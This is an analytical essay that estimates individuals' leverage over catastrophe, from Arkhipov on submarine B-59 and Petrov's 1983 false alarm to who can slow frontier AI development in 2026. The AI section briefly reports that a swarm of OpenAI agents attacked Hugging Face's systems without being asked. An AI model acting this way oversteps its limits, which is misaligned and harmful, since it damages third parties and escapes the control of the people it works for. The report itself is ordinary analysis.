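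The best-known witness is Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-interception team on B-59. In *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he describes about four hours of explosions, after which Savitsky lost his temper, sent for the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and told him to make it ready. Savitsky shouted that the war might already have started. He then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov mentions no vote or veto, and he gives Savitsky at least as much credit as he gives Arkhipov.

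According to *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002), the other submarine commanders did not believe that Savitsky would have given such an order. But two more of B-59's officers, the navigator Viktor Mikhailov and the torpedo officer Anatoly Leonenko, later supported Orlov. Both said that Savitsky ordered the nuclear torpedo prepared while B-59 was submerged, then changed his mind, according to a Peace News summary of their accounts in *Nuclear Folly*, by the historian Serhii Plokhy.

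Leonenko also described a more dangerous moment that is missing from Orlov's account. After B-59 had surfaced, an American aircraft flew low over it with a searchlight and fired tracer bullets close to it. Savitsky, who was on the conning tower with Arkhipov and a signals officer, thought the Americans were attacking. He hurried below and ordered the nuclear torpedo prepared for firing at the destroyer *Cony*. The signals officer, carrying his lamp, then got stuck in the narrow way down. Arkhipov, still at the top, saw that the *Cony* was signalling an apology and shouted to Savitsky to stop.

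The accounts disagree about how far the order got. In a 2012 interview described by the National Security Archive (2022), Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, said that the signals officer blocked Savitsky's way down and that the order never reached the torpedo officer. Neither Ketov nor Leonenko saw the exchange on the tower.

Arkhipov did see it, but his only known public statement is evasive. In a 1997 talk in Moscow, translated as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he said nothing about his own role. He recalled that the searchlight dazzled everyone on the bridge, so the commander physically could not give orders. By the time the commander could see again, it was clear that the aircraft was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov added that the commander could instead have ordered an emergency dive by instinct, and that once they were underwater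 nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been aiming at them.

Arkhipov had a motive to play down the incident, because he thought the newspaper article that first revealed it was an attack on the Soviet armed forces. The commanders' draft report from December 1962, which he probably wrote, mentions no incident on B-59. The National Security Archive takes this omission as a sign that the commanders meant to keep the incident secret. The official silence is therefore only weak evidence that nothing happened.

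Savitsky probably called for the nuclear torpedo at least once, since three of his officers said so, though only decades later. It is less certain that it was Arkhipov who changed Savitsky's mind while they were submerged. There is better evidence that he stopped Savitsky on the surface, but the detailed accounts are second-hand.

### Who had to consent

The rule that all three officers had to agree is the least well supported part of the story. The sources contain at least four other versions of what a captain needed before using his weapons:

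- *An order from the defence minister.* The journalist Alexander Mozgovoi published Orlov's account in a book based on interviews with submariners. Isachenkov (2002), in *Book reveals harrowing moments in missile crisis*, reports its claim that only a direct order from the minister could authorise a nuclear torpedo.
- *Permission from headquarters.* On another submarine, B-130, the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo told his captain that they could not even arm it without this, as Burr and Blanton relate.
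- *A hole in the hull.* The National Security Archive (2012) mentions spoken instructions to use the nuclear torpedoes if the Americans attacked and pierced the hull.
- *An armed attack.* Arkhipov quoted written instructions that allowed a captain to use conventional weapons on the naval commander's order or if somebody attacked the submarine. He quoted no rule for nuclear ones.

Neither Orlov nor Arkhipov mentions a rule that three officers had to agree to fire. In a common variant, the other submarines needed two officers' consent and B-59 needed three because Arkhipov was on board, but no document seems to support this either. If the minister's order was required, no combination of officers on B-59 had the formal authority to fire. In practice, their authority depended on whether the men who handled the torpedo would obey them.

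An order to prepare a torpedo also doesn't prove that the captain would have fired it. On B-130, Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered his crew to prepare the torpedoes, including the nuclear one, to impress the political officer. He then told his subordinates that he didn't intend to use the nuclear torpedo, because the explosion would destroy their own submarine. Savitsky may have been more serious, but in most accounts his order was to prepare the torpedo, and nobody can be sure that he would have gone further.

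### From a torpedo to a war

The historian Martin Sherwin took the strongest view, saying in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited* that firing the torpedo was "guaranteed to trigger a nuclear response". Burr and Blanton also expected a nuclear response, and American aircraft carriers in the area had nuclear depth charges on board.

Other events that day provide some evidence for the opposite view. A Soviet commander in Cuba shot down an American U-2 aircraft without Moscow's permission, killing the pilot. The Joint Chiefs of Staff unanimously urged President Kennedy to bomb the missile site, but he held back because he feared that an attack would lead to a global war. The next morning the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted a settlement. A nuclear explosion that killed thousands of sailors would have put far more pressure on both leaders, but they were looking for a way to end the crisis.

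Five links between Arkhipov's choice and a nuclear war therefore remain guesses:

1. whether Savitsky would have calmed down or noticed the *Cony*'s signal without him;
2. whether the crew would have armed and fired the torpedo without orders from Moscow;
3. whether it would have worked and reached its target;
4. whether the Americans would have replied with nuclear weapons;
5. whether the two governments could then have stopped the fighting at sea.

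Sherwin concluded that the world avoided nuclear war because chance had put Arkhipov on that particular submarine. Showing such a person effect requires comparing Arkhipov with whoever else might have been there. On Leonenko's account, it mattered that an officer with enough authority was still on the tower and could see the signal lamp. Another chief of staff might have done the same. The Americans also forced two submarines without Arkhipov aboard, B-36 and B-130, to the surface, and neither fired. Those two cases don't show that he was replaceable, particularly since Mozgovoi thought Savitsky was the only one of the four captains who considered using a weapon without authority.

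Mozgovoi's opinion is also open to question. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded that poor communications and failing equipment might more than once have led commanders to consider using nuclear torpedoes. If so, the danger came from conditions on several submarines, not only from one man's temper.

### Stanislav Petrov

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received signals from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and later several more. Petrov correctly decided that the alarm was false and told his superiors so. The most widely accepted explanation is that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

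Nobody seems to have a good reason to doubt this part of Petrov's account. Contradicting the computer took courage, because the system's designers were proud that it left the assessment to machines. But Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) also credits his quick thinking with having "averted nuclear war", and a good deal more would have to be true for that claim to hold.

Petrov could not launch anything, and the alarm travelled up the chain of command automatically. At least three command centres stood above his own: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Only the country's top leaders could decide to act. Silence from Petrov would have led to war only if every level above him had also accepted the alarm.

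Soviet planners had arranged their forces to survive a nuclear attack and retaliate afterwards. The usual story also assumes, wrongly, that they were ready to launch as soon as their satellites detected an attack. After a warning, the leadership could issue a preliminary command to prepare the missile forces for a possible launch. During the 1980s the Soviet Union was also developing the ability to fire while an attack was still under way. In either case, the plan was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, so it did not allow a launch on a false alarm alone.

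Petrov's leverage over nuclear war was therefore probably small, but not zero. Plans describe what leaders intend, and no real attack ever tested whether they would wait. Tensions were also high that month, because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. The later checks may also have been less independent than they look. If each of three command centres had a 30% chance of accepting a false alarm, and they judged it separately, the chance that all three would accept it would be 0.3³, or 2.7%. If the two higher centres simply repeated the lowest centre's verdict, the chance would be 30%.

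Petrov may have had much more leverage over a different outcome, which was whether the General Staff spent several minutes believing that an attack was on its way. They might have believed this if he had confirmed the alarm or said nothing. He apparently never claimed to have prevented a nuclear war. He didn't know what would happen if he got it wrong, which is a good reason to admire him, but it doesn't mean that more depended on him.

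### A method for single moments

Political scientists have a more careful way to discuss such moments. In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome of interest. They propose two measures of how critical it was:

- The *probability jump* is how much the chance of the outcome changes as a result of the juncture.
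- *Temporal leverage* is how long the effects last, divided by how long the juncture lasts.

A coalition negotiation that takes two months and settles a country's electoral system for forty years has a temporal leverage of 240, because its result lasts 240 times as long as the negotiation. A negotiation of the same length over a one-year budget has a temporal leverage of 6.

Capoccia and Kelemen also argue that a moment can be critical even if nothing changes. If people seriously considered an alternative and could have chosen it, a historian should not ignore the moment just because they rejected it and the old arrangements survived. This matters for near misses. Suppose the chance of war was 3% on the morning of 27 October and 2% by midnight. Comparing the two would show a change of one percentage point, even if an officer had rejected an option that would have raised the chance to 20%.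 We should therefore estimate the difference in the chance of war between the officer's options, which is the officer's decision leverage.

Once an analyst has fixed the outcome, date, moment and options, as for any measurement of leverage, the method for a single decision comes down to these steps:

1. Write down every link between the worse option and the outcome.
2. Give each link a low and a high probability, with the evidence for both.
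3. Multiply the links, and subtract the chance of the outcome under the better option.
4. Compare how long the effects would have lasted with how long the person had to choose.
5. Repeat the exercise for other people at the same moment.

### Applying it to B-59

The estimate starts from the moment on the conning tower when Arkhipov could either call Savitsky back or let him go. The outcome being estimated is a nuclear attack on the territory of either superpower within a month. No archive contains the probabilities, so the ranges below are deliberately wide guesses. Each range assumes that the earlier events in the chain have already happened.

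| Link | Low | High | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savitsky really called for the nuclear torpedo | 0.6 | 0.95 | Several similar accounts, but late or second-hand |
| Without Arkhipov, nothing else would have stopped him | 0.2 | 0.7 | He had calmed down once already; the *Cony* was signalling |
| The crew would have armed and fired the torpedo | 0.1 | 0.5 | They were exhausted and afraid, but the rules probably forbade it |
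| It would have exploded near American ships | 0.5 | 0.9 | The ships were close, but much of the submarine's equipment was failing |
| The United States would have replied with nuclear weapons | 0.3 | 0.9 | Carriers had them on board; Kennedy had shown restraint over the U-2 |
| The exchange would have spread to the two countries | 0.2 | 0.8 | Forces were on alert, but both leaders wanted to avoid war |

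Multiplying the low figures gives

0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0004,

and multiplying the high figures gives

0.95 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.22.

The result is somewhere between 0.04% and 22%. It is unlikely that all six links were at the same end of their ranges. If every value within a range is equally likely, and the errors in the six estimates are unrelated, the average is about 2.2%, and there is a 90% chance that the true figure lies between roughly 0.4% and 6%. (War could also have started in another way after Arkhipov called Savitsky back. If that had a 10% chance of happening, it would reduce his leverage by a tenth.)

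On these guesses, there would probably have been no nuclear war even without Arkhipov, but it is still reasonable to regard his decision as one of the most important of the century. Sherwin quotes Kennedy as saying that a mistake in the crisis would kill 200 million people. At that figure, a leverage of 2.2% corresponds to 4.4 million expected deaths, and even the lowest estimate corresponds to about 70,000.

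The moment lasted perhaps five minutes, while the effects of a nuclear war would have lasted for at least fifty years, which gives a temporal leverage of about five million. If the juncture is instead the whole thirteen-day crisis, the figure falls to about 1,400. Temporal leverage helps separate lasting changes from temporary ones, but for a choice this brief it depends mostly on when one takes the juncture to begin, so it is more useful to debate the size of the probability jump.

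Arkhipov may not even have had the most leverage on the submarine. Once he had called down, Savitsky had to choose whether to obey, a choice that stories about Arkhipov's refusal can easily overlook. If Savitsky had insisted on firing, only the last four links would have remained before a nuclear war. Their average values multiply to about 6.3%, nearly three times Arkhipov's figure. That is probably too high, because the crew might have been less willing to fire when the brigade's chief of staff openly opposed it.

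The table also shows which new evidence would help. The National Security Archive expects more details when Russia declassifies its files on the submarines' mission. Those files might narrow the ranges for the order, the rules and the crew, but they can't show how Kennedy would have reacted to losing an aircraft carrier.

### How judgement misleads

People who know how an event turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this *hindsight bias* in 1975. He gave people a description of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked them to estimate the chances of four outcomes. Beforehand, he told some of them that one of the four had occurred, and he varied which one. People who were told nothing gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who were told that the British won gave it 57%. For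 a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21% and 38%. Fischhoff had asked everyone to rely only on the description, so the higher estimates came from being told the outcome.

Hindsight bias should make the missile crisis seem safer than it was, since everybody knows it ended peacefully, but vivid stories about how it might have ended can make it seem more dangerous. Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow studied both effects in specialists in international politics in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001).

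The specialists went through the crisis day by day and judged how likely it was, at each point, to end peacefully and how likely it was to end more violently. These two probabilities should add up to 100%, because every possible ending was one or the other. In one condition, the specialists considered all the violent endings together. In another, they first divided them into more specific possibilities, such as fighting confined to the Caribbean or fighting that spread elsewhere, with or without nuclear weapons.

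The specialists who spelled out the possibilities gave violent endings a higher total probability and thought such endings remained possible until later in the thirteen-day crisis. Their estimates for peace and violence could add up to more than 100%. Specialists therefore reached incompatible beliefs about the crisis depending on whether they considered why peace had to come or how war might have come.

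Specialists who had more faith in general laws, such as the reliability of nuclear deterrence, and those who disliked leaving questions open, were more likely to reject suggestions that history could easily have gone differently. However, Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that flexible thinkers were more prone than committed theorists to inflate the probabilities of detailed scenarios.

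This *unpacking effect* also occurs among non-historians. In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. One group estimated that natural causes accounted for 58% of deaths. Another group estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%. The true figure was about 92%, so the unpacked estimate was more accurate. A larger total may mean that people have remembered real possibilities they had overlooked, or that they have given too much weight to imaginary ones. We can't tell which happened in the missile crisis experiment, because nobody knows the true probability of war.

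The six-link table carries the opposite risk, an estimate that is too low. Splitting an event into several routes tends to raise its estimated probability because the routes' probabilities are added, while splitting one route into several necessary steps tends to lower it because the steps' probabilities are multiplied. If six links each have a true probability of 0.9, the chance that all of them happen is 53%. Someone who cautiously gives each link 0.8 will get 26%, about half the correct figure, even though the error on each link is small.

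The table also omits ways a launch could have happened without Savitsky's order. Orlov thought the main danger was an accident involving exhausted men and failing machines, and Captain Joseph Bouchard, who wrote a major study of naval operations in the crisis, agreed. The risk of an accidental launch would add to the total danger from B-59 but add little to Arkhipov's leverage unless he could have prevented it.

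To limit these errors, two analysts can work separately, one starting from the reasons for peace and the other from the routes to war, and then explain why their totals differ. They can also estimate the product directly before they look at the separate links. Nothing completely removes the effect of knowing the ending, so predictions made in advance are better evidence of whether anyone can identify decisive people.

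### Predicting who will be influential

Nuclear crises are too rare to test such predictions on. Online social networks offer millions of cases in which one person shares something and others may or may not pass it on. Marketing companies have a strong interest in finding the people who start large chains of sharing, or *cascades*.

In *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (2007), Duncan Watts and Peter Dodds tested whether unusually influential people drive large cascades. They simulated networks of 10,000 people and called the 10% who influenced the most people "influentials". Each person adopted a new opinion once a large enough share of those who influenced them had done so. With a threshold of 18%, someone influenced by five people adopts the opinion after one of them does (20%), but someone influenced by six needs two, because one is only 17%.

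Watts and Dodds started cascades from one person at a time and compared the results for influentials with those for average people. Influentials started larger cascades, but under most conditions their advantage was modest compared with how many more people they influenced directly. Large cascades depended mainly on whether the network contained enough easily influenced people who were connected to one another. Almost anyone could start a large cascade in a network that did, while even influentials usually failed in one that did not. Watts and Dodds compared this to forest fires, which people don't explain by anything exceptional about the spark.

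A simulation's results depend on its assumptions, and influentials mattered much more in some versions, such as when a few people could reach an enormous number of others. Sinan Aral and Dylan Walker later studied influence among real people in a randomised experiment on a Facebook application with about 1.3 million users. *Identifying Influential and Susceptible Members of Social Networks* (2012) reports that some people were more influential than others, and that influential people were less easily influenced themselves and tended to be connected to one another. These findings don't show that anyone can predict what an influential person's next message will do.

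In *Everyone's an Influencer* (2011), Eytan Bakshy, Jake Hofman and colleagues tried to predict which Twitter users' links would spread widely. They followed 74 million chains of shared links, started by 1.6 million users over two months in 2009. Most links did not spread at all, and the average chain contained only 1.14 people, including the one who started it. Links that spread widely tended to come from users who had many followers and whose earlier links had spread.

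Their model used these facts to sort users into groups and predict the average for each group. It accounted for 98% of the variation in group averages, but only 34% of the variation among individual users. Many followers and past success seemed nearly necessary for a large cascade, but they were far from sufficient. Bakshy and his colleagues therefore suggested that a marketer might do better to pay many ordinary users than a few famous ones, depending on what each would charge.

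The poor predictions could have been due to a lack of data. Travis Martin, Jake Hofman and colleagues examined this possibility in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (2016). Even with far more information about users, their messages and their past success, their best models accounted for less than half of the variation in the size of Twitter cascades. They separated two reasons for failure, ignorance about things that one could in principle know, and luck that would remain even with complete knowledge. The highest possible score is

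1 − (variance due to luck) / (total variance).

Suppose half of all users start cascades that average 100 people and the other half start cascades that average 300. The variance between users is 100² = 10,000. If luck has a standard deviation of 200 people, it adds a variance of 200² = 40,000. Even a forecaster who knew exactly which kind of user was posting could account for at most 10,000 / 50,000, or 20%, of the variation in cascade size.

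Martin and his colleagues then simulated cascades on a network similar to Twitter. Very accurate prediction was possible only when all messages were about equally good and the forecaster knew their quality exactly. Small errors in judging quality considerably reduced the highest accuracy possible. They concluded that their earlier results were probably close to the realistic limit.

Predictions were also poor in a later test outside social networks. Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave 160 teams detailed records of more than 4,000 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15. The best models accounted for about 20% of the variation in school grades and material hardship, and only about 5% for outcomes such as eviction. They were barely better than a simple model with four variables.

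Prediction is easier once a cascade has begun. In *Can Cascades Be Predicted?* (2014), Justin Cheng and colleagues studied photographs on Facebook that people had already reshared five times. They predicted with about 80% accuracy whether a photograph's reshares would roughly double, compared with 50% for guessing. The speed of the early sharing was among the most useful clues. In a naval crisis, the equivalent would be to watch which submarine the destroyers had surrounded, instead of studying the captains' personalities before they left port.

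Evidence about sharing links applies only partly to nuclear weapons. Almost anybody on Twitter can start a cascade, but very few people can fire a nuclear torpedo, so the list of candidates is much shorter. The conditions around a person seem to matter in both cases. A nuclear weapon, a broken radio link and confused instructions made B-59 dangerous whoever was in command.

### What one can know before the event

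Kennedy came close to identifying the right position three days in advance. On 24 October, he and his advisers discussed the signals the navy would use to bring Soviet submarines to the surface. His brother Robert recorded that the president was most worried during those few minutes, and recalled him asking whether they could avoid having their first exchange with a Russian submarine. Kennedy could see that the encounter was dangerous without knowing who Savitsky or Arkhipov were.

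Somebody with full access to Soviet plans could have written a short list, before the crisis, of people who might prove decisive. Burr and Blanton describe five submarines in the Atlantic that carried nuclear torpedoes. Four had one each and were bound for Cuba. The fifth, B-75, carried two and had orders to defend Soviet transport ships with any weapons if the Americans attacked them. A good list would have included the captains, the officers who controlled the nuclear torpedoes, and the American commanders and pilots who would confront them. It would also have included the air-defence commanders in Cuba, one of whom shot down the U-2.

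The list could not have shown which submarine the Americans would trap first, which aircraft would open fire, or who would be left on the tower when a signals officer got stuck. American naval officers writing it would also have underestimated how much depended on the submarine captains and on their own pilots, because they did not know that the submarines had nuclear weapons. Washington sent Moscow a description of its surfacing signals, which might have reduced the danger. The captains later said that they had never received it, according to the National Security Archive's 2012 account, but Peace News states that it reached B-59 before the submarine submerged.

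Petrov's post is an even clearer example. If ten officers shared the shifts equally and a serious false alarm was bound to happen at some point, one of them would certainly have to deal with it, but each had only a 10% chance of being that officer. Studying their characters might have shown who would handle it best, but not who would be on duty. Once the alarm sounded, anyone with the rota could have named the officer, but they would have had only minutes to help him.

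Anyone who claims to do better than this can write down names and a probability for each before the event, then check how often they were right. A reasonable baseline would be a list of whoever holds each dangerous position. Explaining past crises well can't replace this test. Similarly, one of the AI models that diagnosed failed runs was noticeably worse at stopping them live.

Until somebody passes such a test, the best starting point is the position a person holds. Before a crisis, it is usually possible to find out what the holder can physically do, whose consent they need, whether their superiors can reach them, and how long anyone would have to correct a mistake. B-59's captain had a weapon about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, uncertain rules for using it and no contact with Moscow. These were reasons to worry about his position before anyone knew whether he had a bad temper.

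## Working through a current case: who can slow frontier AI development

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that it had put off training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). A few hours later, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI systems may surpass people. Both companies work at the *frontier*, meaning they compete to build the most capable models. Whether Anthropic's decision delays anything outside Anthropic depends on what its rivals do. Nobody yet knows how this case will end, so hindsight can't distort the estimates, but there is much less evidence than for the missile crisis.

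### Stating the question

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating the time at which developers in a given jurisdiction produce AIs above a specified capability level. Anyone who measures leverage over the pace therefore has to name a level and a territory. These are the answers to the checklist for this case:

1. *Outcome:* the date, in months from now, on which any company in the world first deploys a model eight points above today's best on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes this combined measure of capability, likens eight points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.
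2. *Time span:* two years, with shorter and longer spans for comparison.
3. *Moment and candidates:* 30 November 2026; the leading companies and their heads, their boards, governments, and chip suppliers.
4. *Options:* carry on, delay or stop. (Rushing is also possible, so these comparisons understate leverage a little.)
5. *Other people's responses:* at first, none.
6. *Comparison:* stopping against carrying on, so the figures are seat effects.

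### When rivals keep their pace

If one company stops, a competitor will probably deploy something similar later. This *substitution* limits how much a single company can delay. Let t_A be the date on which company A would deploy the model and t_B the date for its fastest rival. If A stops for good and nobody else changes plans, the first deployment moves back by

delay = max(0, t_B − t_A).

If the leading company stops alone, the result is delayed only until the second-place company reaches it, so the delay equals the leader's lead. If the leader only pauses, the delay is the length of the pause or the lead, whichever is shorter. A second-place company that stops alone causes no delay.

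Nobody knows the dates in advance, so the calculation has to average over the possible dates. Suppose A is equally likely to need four, six or eight months, and so is B, independently of A. A third company, C, is further behind and will certainly need 14 months.

| Decision | Average wait for the first deployment (months) | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone carries on | 5.1 | – |
| A delays by a month and a half | 5.6 | 0.5 |
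| A stops | 6.0 | 0.9 |
| A and B both delay by a month and a half | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| A and B both stop | 14.0 | 8.9 |

A's delay of a month and a half delays frontier AI development by only about two weeks. A and B each have a leverage of 0.9 months, but somebody who could stop both would have 8.9 months, about ten times as much. The two companies' figures add up to only 1.8 months, far less than the joint figure, because either company can replace the other. On the committee that ruled on the chemical plant, the members' figures added up to more than the committee's own.

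Whether anyone *ever* deploys such a model follows the rule under which any one of the three officers could launch, since one willing company is enough. A very cautious company, like the least willing officer, has little influence because its refusal matters only if all the others refuse too.

The same reasoning applies to joining a race. A forum discussion, *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, suggests that Anthropic's work might not bring powerful AI closer, since several organisations are already racing, but might still make the race worse. A company can't easily claim both that its research changes little because rivals would do it anyway, and that its own pause would gain a lot of time. Both claims can be true only if rivals would follow the company in slowing down more readily than in speeding up.

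### How far apart the developers are

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than 6–12 months (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). On those figures, one American company that stops alone gains a few months at most, and a government that stops all of them gains 6–12 months. Amodei had argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. No single company has a lead that long, and the lead that all the American companies hold over Chinese models would barely reach the one-year minimum.

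Epoch AI has measured a related gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed models, which developers keep on their own computers. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates that finding to 29 May and gives a longer lag of 6–7 months for cyber capabilities in October.

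The four-month lag measures how long a follower took to reach a level that somebody else had already reached, so it isn't an estimate of how much time closed developers could gain by stopping together. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives an example from June. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a different index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60. The 3.4 months don't show how long GLM's developer would need to reach 60, let alone a level that nobody has yet shown to be possible.

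The size of the gap also depends on the choice of tests. According to *How far behind are open models*, the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, which would turn four months into nearly eight. The post also warns that private testers sometimes reach open models through outside providers who run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap. Epoch's figure compares open models with closed ones, but a closed company that stops alone has to worry about the next closed company, which is probably closer behind.

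The measured lag also comes from a period when the leaders were still developing AI. Followers can learn from a leader by *distillation*, which means training a model on another model's answers. Willison reports that Amodei has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. If followers depend heavily on distillation, stopping the leaders would slow the followers too, and the delay would be longer than the measured lag.

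### When rivals respond

Amodei's case for acting alone is that rivals will change their pace in response. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy one another's good practices. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few candidates do so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that being ahead gives a company more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field.

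In the example with three companies, B's response matters more than A's delay. If B also delays by a month and a half, the gain rises from 0.5 months to 1.5. If B instead responds by getting its model ready a month sooner, the first deployment comes after 4.8 months on average, slightly earlier than if A had never delayed. So we can't be sure that A's delay will postpone the first deployment unless we know how B will react.

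The events of 2026 give some evidence about how companies react. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. By 19 August Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, had compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. The companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

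In September, Amodei proposed three steps:

- *Embedded evaluators.* Each company gives outside evaluators the sort of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
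- *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones and to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. This is the clearest case of one company matching another, but it concerns inspection and does not slow anyone down. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praises both commitments but adds that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

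OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. It says the pause has a "real competitive cost" and complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Without that knowledge, a company can't tell whether its pause gains any time.

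It is hard to know how much of this restraint was a response to competitors. Amodei cites the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons for his September proposal, and he mentions similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. Companies alarmed by the same events will slow down at about the same time, even if none of them influences the others. The evaluator commitment is better evidence of influence because OpenAI adopted a specific measure that Anthropic had just announced.

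### What the delay in November may achieve

Anthropic moved pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a language model, from November to January. Amodei says no safety or security incident prompted the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and will make up part of the lost time. But dozens of engineers have already moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 other employees are following them. Anthropic will also extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. The next model's release could therefore be delayed by more or less than six weeks.

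Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. The purpose is to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the tools that staff use in the meantime, a wait of w days costs

w × (1 − 1/s) days.

UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) mentions that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. Setting s to 2 gives a loss of seven days of progress. But staff can keep using the previous model while they wait, so s should be much closer to 1. If the new model makes them 20% faster than the previous one, the wait loses a little over two days. The legal minimum that Amodei proposes, 60–90 days, would lose 10–15 days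 on the same assumption. The wait may be more useful for inspecting a model before it starts work on its successor than for slowing development.

UNN attributes the difference between the 14 days and the 60–90 Amodei proposed to investors, who want new models quickly. Anthropic had listed its shares only eleven days earlier, raising $81.3 billion. But the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's price is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors reacted badly to the delay.

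### Governments, boards and chip suppliers

A government can stop several companies at once, which made a tenfold difference in the example. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require American companies to pace frontier development, with almost no preparation. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in June asking developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. If companies complied and would otherwise have released their models immediately, the choice between the two drafts changed the date of every American release by up to two months. Two months is longer than Anthropic's delay, and no domestic rival could have taken advantage of the extra wait.

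Delays are expensive, which helps explain why companies rarely volunteer for them. In a June post, Willison (2026) argues that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. Each week of delay uses up part of that period.

The government's main public step in the autumn left the pace alone. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks each company for four layers of control:

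1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
2. an internal team that checks those controls;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest.

The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. It also doesn't set up a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord will probably have almost no effect on when the next large gain in AI capability arrives, though the audits could still affect how safe the models are.

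Congress could do more. Amodei proposes legislation that would include mandatory testing by the government or licensed bodies, with the power to block dangerous models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough and, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei rejects a pause or ban as infeasible and undesirable, citing AI's benefits, his belief that companies can build it safely, and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. thezvi doubts the last reason because he thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei suggests, and that Chinese developers would be even less likely to push the frontier forward by themselves.

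China's leverage depends on what the United States does. While American companies are ahead, a Chinese halt would hardly change the date of the first deployment. If the American companies had already stopped, that date would depend mostly on Chinese developers, and China's leverage would rise steeply. Cole's leverage rose in the same way when the officers answered aloud and the first two said yes.

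A board's leverage over the date can't exceed its company's, because it can act only through the company. It may be smaller. In 2023, for example, employees and Microsoft reversed the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman. Employees therefore perhaps belong among the candidates too. In July, 1,324 people at frontier companies signed a letter in favour of pacing, and they could slow a company by refusing to work.

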